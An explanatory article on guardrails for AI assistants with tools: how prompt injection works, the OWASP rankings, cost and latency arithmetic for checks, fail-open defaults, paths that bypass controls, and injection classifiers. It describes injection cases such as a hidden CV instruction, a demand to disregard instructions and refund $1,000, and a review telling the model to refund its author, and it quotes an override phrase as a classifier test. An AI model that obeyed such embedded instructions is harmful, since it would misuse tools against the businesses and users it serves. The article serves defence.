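# Guardrails in deployed AI assistants: stopping prompt injection and unsafe tool calls while controlling cost

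## What guardrails protect against and what they cost

A guardrail is a check outside a language model's own reasoning that can allow, change, flag or stop an input, an action or a reply. Companies put guardrails around assistants, which are deployed products that use a large language model to answer users and may also act for them. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Some guardrails are a few lines of ordinary code, such as a limit on message length. Others are classifiers, or additional language models that check the work of the main model, which is the one that does the user's task.

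Most checks cost money, nearly all add some delay, and all of them make mistakes. A company that adds one needs to know what it prevents, how often it is wrong, and how much the check and its mistakes cost.

### One request, step by step

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

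Before that message reaches the main model, the shop's software puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the shop's developers, on refund policy and tone for example, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. The software may also add retrieved text, such as passages from help pages or product reviews that look relevant to kettles. The system prompt, the user message and any retrieved text make up the model's context, which the model receives as one long run of text.

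The model can't access the order database directly, so it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function, in this case an order lookup. The shop's software runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then processes the whole context again and produces either another tool call (refund $40) or a reply to the customer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes this as a loop that ends when the model returns a response without tool calls or another exit condition is met, such as a maximum number of turns. The guide uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model controls the work in this way, which excludes simple chatbots.

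The context mixes text from people with very different rights. The shop wrote the system prompt and the customer wrote the message, but anyone may have written the product review. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Direct injection comes through the user's message, as in the OpenAI guide's example of a user who tells the assistant to disregard its instructions and refund $1,000. Indirect injection comes through other content the model reads.

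*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates indirect injection with recruitment software. A model scores CVs, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. SQL injection is an old attack in which a web form passes an attacker's text to a database, which runs it as a command. Developers can reliably prevent this because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token (a short word or part of one) from the tokens so far. For that reason, David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges. On this view, the damage from an injection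 is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, which for the shop means refunds and emails.

### What the checks are for

Guardrails serve three security goals. The first is to block prompt injection, so that a product review containing a hidden instruction to refund its author does not lead to a refund. The second is to refuse unsafe tool calls, whatever their cause. For example, if the model misreads an order and proposes a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, the call is wrong even though no attacker is involved. The third is to stop replies that violate policy, such as one that gives a customer another customer's home address.

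The OpenAI guide lists guardrails for each of these, from injection classifiers to filters for personal data in replies. It recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money it can move. A high rating can trigger a further check or a handover to a human. OpenAI expects no single guardrail to be enough, and pairs them with ordinary security measures such as authentication and access control.

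The economic goals are just as concrete:

- Money per request. A question about opening hours should cost a cent or two, and a check on it should not cost more than the answer.
- Delay. A check that takes two seconds before each of three tool calls keeps the customer waiting six seconds longer.
- A ceiling on total spending. An assistant that retries a failed lookup all night should stop at a limit that the shop chose in advance.

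The cost ceiling is a separate goal because the average price of a request is a poor guide to the highest. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security points out in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that one user request can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes. The bill is the same whether an attacker causes this on purpose or an agent gets stuck in a loop.

### How practitioners rank the risks

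The best-known ranking of these dangers comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes top-ten lists for software developers. The OWASP GenAI Security Project published its list for language model applications, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), in August 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security vendor Invicti, describes how each risk's ranking changed from the 2025 edition.

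| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

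According to SC Media, an AI system has excessive agency when it has more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. A clear example is a support assistant that can refund any amount to any account. Unbounded consumption, which rose four places, covers applications that let someone run the model without adequate limits. Invicti notes that OWASP now frames it around cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends next to nothing to trigger computation that is expensive for the victim.

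Earlier editions ranked risks by practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' collective judgment, but they wanted the data to be able to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

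Practitioners' rankings and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom for practitioners and near the top in the data, Invicti reports. Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. It ranks first, but would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the danger. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if injection seldom worked or victims seldom noticed it, and reported incidents alone can't distinguish these cases. Prompt injection's first place rests on the judgment of people who attack and defend such systems, which is respectable evidence but of a different kind from a tally of losses.

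Excessive agency is a better-supported risk. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, in the announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. In the ReversingLabs article, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects to the remedy of giving agents less power, because it also makes an AI system less able to find and close its own security gaps. His objection has some force for agents that maintain software, but little for a shop assistant, which does not repair itself and can do most of its job with a refund tool limited to small sums.

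### How a conversation turns into a bill

Providers charge for model use by the token. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens (everything the model reads) and output tokens (everything it writes) have separate prices, and on current lists output usually costs about five times as much. Tool names, descriptions, calls and results all count. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF is about 125,000. At Anthropic's price of $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the web page costs half a cent and reading the paper costs 25 cents.

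A long session costs more than the sum of its messages, because the model keeps no memory between calls. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as independent and stateless, so the software has to supply the earlier conversation every time. OpenAI can store the conversation on the developer's behalf, but it still bills all the earlier input tokens again at each step. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) works out the consequence. If each turn adds *t* tokens and the conversation runs for *n* turns, the total input is

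$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n} k\,t = t\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the number of turns. With 500 tokens per turn, ten turns cost 27,500 input tokens and twenty turns cost 105,000, nearly four times as many. A system prompt adds its own length once per turn on top. In an assistant with tools, each pass through the loop counts as a turn, so a single customer message that leads to five tool calls re-sends the context five times.

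Prompt caching reduces this cost because the provider stores the part of the context it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. On most Anthropic models, writing to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and each later read costs a tenth of it, so caching saves money after one read. The discount is steeper for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, which costs $2 per million fresh input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026).

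*Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening an agent's context, counts a fresh token as one unit of cost and a cached token as a tenth of a unit. With *F* fresh tokens, *K* cached tokens and *S* tokens read by any extra model calls that summarise old material, the input bill is

$$B = F + 0.1\,K + S$$

In the twenty-turn conversation above, 10,000 tokens are new and 95,000 are repeats. Perfect caching with no summaries cuts the bill from 105,000 units to 19,500, a saving of 81 percent. Real savings tend to be smaller. *ACEM* (2026) cites an evaluation of caching at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in which caching made agent workloads 41 to 80 percent cheaper and 13 to 31 percent faster. Savings fall short partly because a cache only helps while the beginning of the context stays the same. In the *Beyond Token Savings* estimates, clearing an old message turns everything after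 it into new input. A guardrail that edits earlier text would have the same effect.

Even with the discount on repeated text, its cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. Over a hundred turns of 500 tokens each, the repeated text costs about five times as much as the new text, even at a tenth of the price. *Beyond Token Savings* distinguishes the largest single prompt from the total over all calls, and limiting the context size caps only the largest prompt.

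The cost of running an agent can vary widely even on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Input tokens dominated the cost even with caching. The most expensive run of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Accuracy tended to peak at intermediate cost, and the expensive runs showed more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, systematically underestimating it. Coding agents use over a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, so these amounts do not carry over to a shop assistant. However, the shop's software also re-sends its history, so input tokens build up in the same way. If the most expensive runs are mostly unproductive,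 a spending cap should lose fewer good answers than one might fear.

Checks add their own token costs. A checking model that reads the entire conversation before every tool call processes the same growing input as the main model, billed at the checking model's own rate.

### The running example

The shop needs figures to compare checks, and all the figures in the table are invented. A screen is a fast classifier that scores text for signs of attack or policy violation. A judge is a language model that decides whether a proposed tool call is safe and whether the user authorised it.

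| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Requests per month | 1,000,000 |
| Main model, per request | $0.02 |
| Fast screen, per request | $0.0002 |
| Judge, per request | $0.002 |
| Requests that carry an attack | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of wrongly stopping a customer | $5 |
| Cost of a successful attack | $500 |

The three model prices are realistic. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, a request with 8,000 fresh input tokens and 400 output tokens costs $0.02. A check with 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs $0.002 on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.0002 on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest flagship model on OpenAI's autumn 2026 price list. The costs of a lost customer and of a successful attack are much less certain, and a real company would have to estimate its own.

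The main model costs the shop $20,000 a month. Screening every request adds $200, and judging every request once adds $2,000. If all 1,000 attacks that month succeeded, they would cost $500,000.

### Counting errors

Two rates describe how a single check errs:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items stopped}}{\text{all harmless items}} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful items let through}}{\text{all harmful items}}$$

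The false positive rate applies to the shop's 999,000 harmless requests, while the miss rate applies to its 1,000 attacks. If the screen has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent, it stops 900 attacks but also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The blocked harmless requests cost $49,950, and the 100 missed attacks cost another $50,000 if they all succeed. With $200 for the screen itself, the total is $100,150, compared with $500,000 without a screen.

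In this example, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point costs as much as raising the miss rate by ten. Running the screen costs only $200, the same as wrongly stopping 40 customers. Whether the screen is worth buying depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only one request in 10,000 carried an attack, the screen would be a bad purchase, because the shop would lose about $55,200 a month with it and $50,000 without it.

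The calculation so far assumes that every missed attack works. The attack success rate drops that assumption, because it measures the whole system:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that achieve the attacker's goal}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

An attack that gets past the screen may still fail because the main model ignores it or the refund tool rejects the amount. If the main model follows one in five of the attacks that reach it, the shop's 100 misses become 20 successes, an attack success rate of 2 percent. A more resistant main model also makes the screen worth less. Without the screen, 200 attacks would succeed and cost the shop $100,000. With the screen, the shop pays about $60,150, so the screen saves roughly $40,000 instead of roughly $400,000.

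An attack's success rate per attempt can make a defence look stronger than it is, since attackers may try again. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and he advises logging failed tool calls, which may reveal attackers while they are still practising.

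## Where checks sit in a request and when they run

Software can check a request at five points: the user's message, any retrieved text, each tool call the model proposes, each tool result, and the reply. Vendors divide the path slightly differently. Microsoft's Foundry service has four of these points, with no separate one for retrieved text. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing agent policies, has eight points because it also includes the start and end of a session and the moment between the model's response and any action on it.

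A check that runs later in a request has more information, but it can prevent less, and the company has already spent more on the request by then.

| Checkpoint | What the check reads | What it can still prevent | What the company has already paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's message | Everything | Nothing except the check |
| Retrieved text | Passages from help pages, reviews or files | The main model reading a passage | The search and the input check |
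| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and arguments | The tool's effect | At least one pass of the main model |
| Tool result | Whatever the tool returned | The main model reading the result | The model passes so far and the tool's work |
| Reply | The finished text | The user reading it | The whole request |

Only an input check can stop a request before the main model costs anything. On Amazon Bedrock, a blocked message incurs only the charge for the check, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. But an input check has limited information. It can't catch an instruction hidden in a product review, because the review isn't part of the customer's message. Microsoft notes that classifiers often receive isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read.

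A system can first detect indirect injection in retrieved text. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, an open-source library of checks, includes "retrieval rails" that can reject retrieved passages. False alarms do less harm here than at the input. If a check wrongly drops one product review, the model can still answer from the others, whereas a false alarm on the customer's message leaves the customer without an answer.

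A check on a proposed tool call can use the most specific evidence, for example that the model is about to refund $400 on a $40 order. It is also the last chance to prevent an irreversible effect. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders, so a short rule denies any proposed call with an external recipient address. The rule works without judging whether the email looks suspicious. Harder cases need a judge, and a later section covers how accurate judges are.

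A check on a tool's result runs after the tool has acted, so it can't stop a refund. It still helps with tools that only fetch text, such as a search of incoming email, because the software can replace a hostile result before the model reads it. A check on the model's reply also runs too late to undo any action. Blocking a reply costs more than any other block because Bedrock charges for evaluating the message, running the model and evaluating the reply, even though the customer gets no answer. When the only problem is personal data, Bedrock can mask it and send the rest of the reply.

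### Guardrails and tripwires in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit) is an open-source library for building assistants that use tools. In the SDK, an agent is a language model with its instructions, tools and guardrails. The SDK's guide *Guardrails* describes three types of checks.

An input guardrail is a function that receives the same input as the agent and returns a true-or-false value called a tripwire. If the tripwire is true, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. An output guardrail does the same with the agent's final output. The function can be as simple as a search for forbidden words, or it can call another model. OpenAI's example is a customer support agent that people might use for their maths homework. A cheap model reads each message first, and if it detects homework, the expensive model never starts.

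The test in the sample code for this example is reversed. The tripwire goes off when the message is *not* homework, so the check would let homework through and stop genuine customers. The version in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* is correct. This mistake is easy to make, but a developer would catch it by sending one message that the check should stop and one that it should pass.

A tool guardrail belongs to a particular tool and runs every time the model calls it, before the tool executes, after it, or both. It has three possible outcomes:

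- `allow` lets the call or result through.
- `rejectContent` skips the call, or replaces the result, and gives the model a message instead. The run continues.
- `throwException` halts the run immediately.

If the shop's model proposes that $400 refund by mistake, the check can reject the call with a message that the refund exceeds the order total. The model can then correct the amount, and the customer still gets $40. Halting makes more sense if an injected instruction led the model to propose the refund, since the instruction is still in the context and may produce another bad call. Rejection also requires running the main model again on the whole context.

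OpenAI also publishes Guardrails, a separate library of ready-made checks that developers can add to the SDK. When a tool-level check finds a violation, the library rejects by default so that the assistant can explain the problem to the user, but developers can set it to halt instead (OpenAI's *Quickstart*). *Quickstart* also advises developers to add a user's message to the conversation history only after it passes the checks. Otherwise the software resends the blocked message on every later turn. A blocked message of 500 tokens would add 9,500 input tokens over the next nineteen turns, and the main model would process the attack each time.

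The SDK can also pause for a person to review sensitive actions. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, such as one that cancels an order, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns the run's saved state. The company's software then approves or rejects the call and resumes the same run, immediately or much later.

Developers can also set a check to record violations without stopping anything. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a setting that suppresses the error and leaves the company's own code to handle the result. This is a good way to introduce a new check. The shop could run it on real traffic for a week and count how many harmless requests it would have stopped, at $5 each, before turning on blocking. Microsoft's Foundry has a similar option that labels content without blocking it, but it is available for models and not yet for agents.

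### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check finishes before the next step starts. A parallel check runs at the same time as that step. If a check takes $t_c$ seconds and the main model takes $t_m$ seconds, the customer waits

$$t_{\text{blocking}} = t_c + t_m \qquad\qquad t_{\text{parallel}} = \max(t_c,\, t_m)$$

If a check takes 0.3 seconds and the main model takes two seconds, the user waits 2.3 seconds when the check blocks the model and two seconds when they run in parallel.

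Input guardrails in the Agents SDK run in parallel with the model by default. OpenAI's guide warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check trips. The default appears stable, since OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the guide, describes the same behavior, and OpenAI's current example of a blocking check explicitly turns parallel execution off. However, the SDK changes quickly, and OpenAI's (2026) package page lists seven releases in August 2026 alone. A team that depends on one mode should therefore set it in its own code.

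Running checks in parallel usually adds little token cost. NVIDIA has an experimental feature that starts generating the reply while the input checks run. In an example from NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, 2 percent of requests are unsafe. The other 98 percent avoid the delay, and the company pays for the discarded tokens on the unsafe 2 percent. For the shop, discarding 20,000 replies would cost $400 a month and save 0.3 seconds for each of 980,000 customers. That is about 0.04 cents per customer, which many shops would pay.

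Tools that have already run are a more serious problem. A fast parallel input check will normally finish before the model's first tool call, but a slow one, or a fast one under heavy load, may not. This does little harm if the tool only looks up an order, but if it issues a refund, the money has gone. The SDK also had a fault that let tools execute in streamed runs after an input tripwire was already known to have gone off. A release note reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a fix for this from April 2026.

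The shop could avoid the race by letting the main model start immediately but making the refund tool wait for the input check's result. If the check blocked the request, the shop would waste a few tokens but issue no refund. OpenAI recommends blocking execution when starting the main agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel execution when low delay matters more than avoiding wasted work.

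A check that masks a customer's card number has to finish before the model starts, because the model needs the masked message as its input. The Guardrails library runs such checks in a "preflight" stage before the model call, while checks in its "input" stage run alongside the call. Reply checks have to wait for the model to write text, and by default the library holds the reply until every check has finished. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating text may briefly appear if the software instead shows the reply as the model writes it. A later section covers ways to screen a reply while it streams.

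Checks at the same checkpoint can also run in parallel with each other. Bedrock evaluates a message against all the configured policies at once, so the customer waits only for the slowest. NVIDIA's library can instead run model-based checks in order and stop at the first that blocks, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. This takes longer but saves the cost of the remaining checks when one blocks. Most requests are harmless and go through every check, so the saving is small unless blocks are common.

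### When an input check pays for itself

OpenAI presents a cheap guardrail as a way to keep a costly model from running. Whether this saves money depends on how many requests the check stops. Let $c$ be the cost of the check, $m$ the cost of the main model for one request, and $s$ the share of requests that the check stops. Without a check, $N$ requests cost $Nm$. With a blocking check, they cost

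$$Nc + (1-s)Nm$$

which is less than $Nm$ when

$$s > \frac{c}{m}$$

A check saves money only if the share of requests it stops exceeds its cost per request divided by the main model's. In the running example, the threshold is $0.0002 / $0.02, or 1 percent. The screen costs $200 for the shop's million requests, and it avoids $600 of main-model use if it stops 3 percent of them but only $20 if it stops 0.1 percent. A judge that reads every message at $0.002 would have to stop more than 10 percent.

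The threshold falls as the main model's cost per request rises. If 6,000 of the 8,000 input tokens in a typical request came from the cache, the request would cost $0.0086 instead of $0.02 at GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, and the screen would have to stop about 2.3 percent of requests to break even. For an agent that makes many passes and costs $0.20 per request, the threshold drops to 0.1 percent.

The formula assumes that a stopped request costs nothing in main-model tokens, which is only true of a blocking check. If a share $r$ of the request's cost is still unspent when the check trips, the condition becomes

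$$s > \frac{c}{r\,m}$$

When a parallel check runs on an assistant that answers in one pass, $r$ is close to zero, and the check almost never saves more tokens than it uses. If the request needs five equally expensive passes and the check trips during the first, $r$ is 0.8 and the threshold rises only from 1 to 1.25 percent. Parallel checks therefore keep most of the saving in long agent runs.

Blocking attacks is rarely enough to bring a check past the threshold, because so few requests contain them. In the running example, one request in 1,000 contains an attack, so even a perfect screen would save only $20 in tokens. To pay for itself, a check has to stop something more common, such as homework questions, spam or messages meant for another company.

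An inaccurate check can also appear to save money by turning away customers. The screen in the earlier example, with its 1 percent false positive rate, stops 1.09 percent of traffic. It saves $218 in tokens and costs $200, which reduces the model bill by a net $18 a month. But more than nine-tenths of the token saving comes from blocking customers the shop wanted to serve, and losing them costs $49,950. A company that judges a screen by the fall in its model bill would count these wrongly blocked requests as savings.

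A security check saves money mainly by preventing damage rather than by saving tokens. If the main model follows one attack in five, an attack that reaches it costs the shop $100 on average in losses and two cents in tokens.

### When the check itself fails

Checks sometimes crash, time out or return an answer that the rest of the program can't read. A system fails open if it then carries on as though the check had passed, and fails closed if it stops the request.

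OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. When a check can't run, the library reports that the tripwire did not go off, and the request continues. A strict mode raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure", which may confuse engineers who use "fail-safe" for a system that stops when something breaks. The *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example of why a check might not run, so with the default setting, one typo in a configuration file could disable a check on all traffic while every request appears to pass it.

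The better mode depends on what the check protects. Suppose the shop's input screen is down for 1 percent of the month, about seven hours, and 10,000 requests arrive in that time. If the screen fails open, ten attacks reach the main model, two succeed, and the shop loses $1,000. If it fails closed, the shop turns away 9,990 customers with harmless requests and loses $49,950. Failing open is cheaper as long as fewer than one request in 21 is an attack.

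This estimate assumes that attacks are as rare during the outage as at other times, but they may be more common if an attacker notices the outage or can cause it. Failing closed is also less disruptive at the refund tool. If one request in fifty leads to a refund, it affects about 200 customers, and the shop can queue their refunds for a person to handle instead of refusing them. The shop could reasonably let the input screen fail open and raise an alarm, while having the refund check fail closed.

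For cybersecurity work, where agents may run commands against real systems, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed, blocking a tool call if its review times out or is unavailable. Microsoft's specification also calls for failing closed, whether the failure is in the policy, the evidence it relies on or the processing of its verdict.

Software can also fail open by accident. NVIDIA's release notes for version 0.24 of its library describe two such faults, both now fixed. When the library could not parse a content-safety model's response, it treated the check as successful. When someone requested checks that could not run on the supplied messages, the library's server returned a pass. The release also reports policy blocks separately from failed checks. Operators need this distinction because a rise in blocks may mean an attack, while a rise in failures means something is broken.

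### Actions that no check covers

Requests can bypass guardrails even when a company has configured them correctly. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose the shop has a reception agent that hands refund requests to a refund agent. If a developer attaches an input guardrail to the refund agent, where it seems most useful, it will never run on requests that come through the reception agent.

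Tool guardrails also have gaps, because they apply only to functions that the developer has defined as tools. They don't cover handoffs between agents, the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files, or the tools that OpenAI hosts. The guide's Python edition, *Guardrails*, lists web search, file search and the code interpreter among the hosted tools. These gaps matter because web search brings in text from strangers, and shell commands can do more damage than almost any function a shop would write. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which works for the refund function but not for a built-in tool that has no place to attach a check.

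Other vendors' products also have gaps. In Microsoft's Foundry, an agent's guardrail replaces the guardrail of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's violence filter covers only user input and output, so its tool calls and tool results go unscanned. On Bedrock, developers can set the guardrail to check only the user's prompt, and not search results or conversation history, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. This reduces the amount of text to check but misses the usual route for indirect injection. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, skips output guardrails on streamed replies because those guardrails need the complete text.

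In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how much of an agent's activity such controls reach. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including sending a tool request over the network, starting a program, opening a network connection directly, and scheduling a task for later. They then worked out which paths a control can check from different positions in the system, such as the harness (the software that runs the model's loop and executes its tool calls) and the kernel (the core of the operating system).

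| Position of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | The content of each tool request |
| Gateway that all tool traffic must cross | 3 | The content of each tool request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

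These counts leave out paths whose coverage depends on how a company sets up its system. Five of the 15 paths bypass every position above the kernel, so combining a gateway with a permission system doesn't close them. One of the five is a program that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends. A kernel-level control can check such a program, but it has no record of which tool or conversation an operation belongs to. For example, it might record that a process opened a file, but not that a customer had asked for a refund.

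Toyoda and colleagues also tested the designs on running systems. They replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, and compared each control's own log with a separate record from the kernel. A harness permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and reading credentials, took effect without any check. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Used together, the two approaches should have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not run that combination. ActPlane was also hard to deploy because it loaded on only one of the kernel versions they tried.

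Eight of the 15 actions in the test went unchecked, but the share in ordinary use may differ because the mix of actions was chosen for the test. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. An action counts as checked if it crossed a point where a policy could apply, even if the policy made the wrong decision.

The gaps matter most for agents that can run code or shell commands. If the shop's assistant can only look up orders, issue refunds and send emails, and all three functions have tool guardrails, every action the model can request goes through a check. Giving it a shell would open most of the paths that skip these checks.

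Before each test, the guardscope software sends an action that the policy must deny, and it starts measuring only after the control refuses that action. A company could do the same whenever it deploys a new version of its assistant, for instance by attempting a $10,000 refund on a test order. A refusal would show that the check is running, that the tool call reaches it, and that its condition isn't reversed.

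## Screening text for injected instructions

Before the main model acts on a text, an injection screen checks it for instructions that should not be there. A company can place a screen at three of the five checkpoints: the user's message, retrieved text and tool results. Companies need screens because the main model may follow a command in a product review instead of treating it as part of the review.

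### Why models obey text they should only read

The assistant's software tags the developers' instructions, the user's messages and the tool results to show where each part of the context comes from, and AI companies train their models to give these sources different amounts of authority. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as everything else, and nothing stops the model from giving more weight to other clues.

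Style is one of those clues, and it can outweigh the tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a small classifier to tell the tags apart from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifier rated the model's own reasoning 85 percent likely, on average, to be reasoning. The figure was still 85 percent when they tagged the whole conversation as user text.

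The same kind of measurement predicted which injections would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2 percent in the group where the model confused the sources least and 70 percent in the group where it confused them most.

Marking untrusted text still helps. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put third-party text only in tool results, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. It also recommends quoting the text in JSON, a data format whose rules stop an attacker from closing the quotation early. Microsoft (2025) has a related technique called spotlighting, in which software puts random markers around the untrusted text, inserts a symbol between its words, or encodes it in base64, which a model can decode but which doesn't look like ordinary prose. The developer then uses the system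 prompt to tell the model never to obey anything in the marked text.

Microsoft calls spotlighting a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes a successful injection less likely but doesn't rule it out. Encoding a document in Base64 makes it at least a third longer, because Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, and Microsoft warns that large documents may exceed the input limit. Developers can apply these measures to all untrusted text, whether or not a screen has flagged it.

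### How a screen turns text into a score

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small open classifier that companies can run themselves. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It receives a piece of text, without information about the user's request or the available tools, and returns a score between 0 and 1. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a blunt command to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The developer chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and flags any text that scores higher.

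Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at once. Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel, so an average web page of 2,500 tokens becomes five segments. If the software raises an alarm whenever any segment scores above the threshold, each of the five can cause a false alarm.

According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the training data mixes harmless web text and ordinary prompts with known attacks, synthetic injections and attacks that testers had used on earlier versions. For each example, the standard training objective, called cross-entropy, is

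$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless text, and $p$ is the score. Training adjusts the parameters to make $L$ small, which pushes scores towards 1 on attacks and towards 0 on harmless text. Meta adds a penalty that depends on a quantity called energy,

$$E = -\log\big(e^{f_0} + e^{f_1}\big)$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the classifier's raw outputs for "benign" and "malicious". The penalty applies when a harmless example has a large negative energy, which happens when a raw output is very high. This discourages the classifier from fitting the harmless training examples too closely and so misjudging harmless text of an unfamiliar kind.

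Meta credits this change with a large improvement. On its private English test, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2 percent of attacks and the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5 percent. Measures that summarize results over all thresholds can hide poor performance at the low false positive rates that matter in deployment. On one common measure of this kind, the probability that the model scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text, the first version already reached 98.7 percent and the new version reaches 99.8 percent.

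The training labels also determine what the screen detects. Prompt Guard 2 classifies text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether the attempt is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the first version's "injection" label because it was too broad to be useful. If a reviewer politely asks the assistant for a refund in a product review, the text might therefore get a low score.

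Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial screen, has one shield for user messages and another for documents. The document shield looks for commands to falsify information, collect data, gain access to systems or commit fraud, as well as attempts to change the system's rules. Microsoft trains Prompt Shields on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Each result contains two true-or-false values, one for whether the service detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the text. In annotate-only mode, the service can detect an attack without filtering the text.

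### What to do after an alarm

The software can block the request, remove the flagged text, or pass it on with a warning. Blocking makes most sense for a direct injection, where the suspicious text is the customer's own message. For a tool result, Anthropic advises developers to run the tool and give its raw output to a small model such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the suggested prompt, the small model checks whether the text contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant, override its system prompt or cause actions the user did not request. It must judge only whether such instructions are present, not whether they would succeed, and return only true or false. If it returns true, the main model receives an error or a stripped summary instead of the original.

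Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, warns the main model about suspicious text but still passes the text on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a mode with fewer permission prompts, explains that a check scans file contents, web pages, command output and other tool results before they enter the context. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the check adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. Anthropic calls this check a "prompt-injection probe" but does not say whether it reads the text itself or a model's internal activations.

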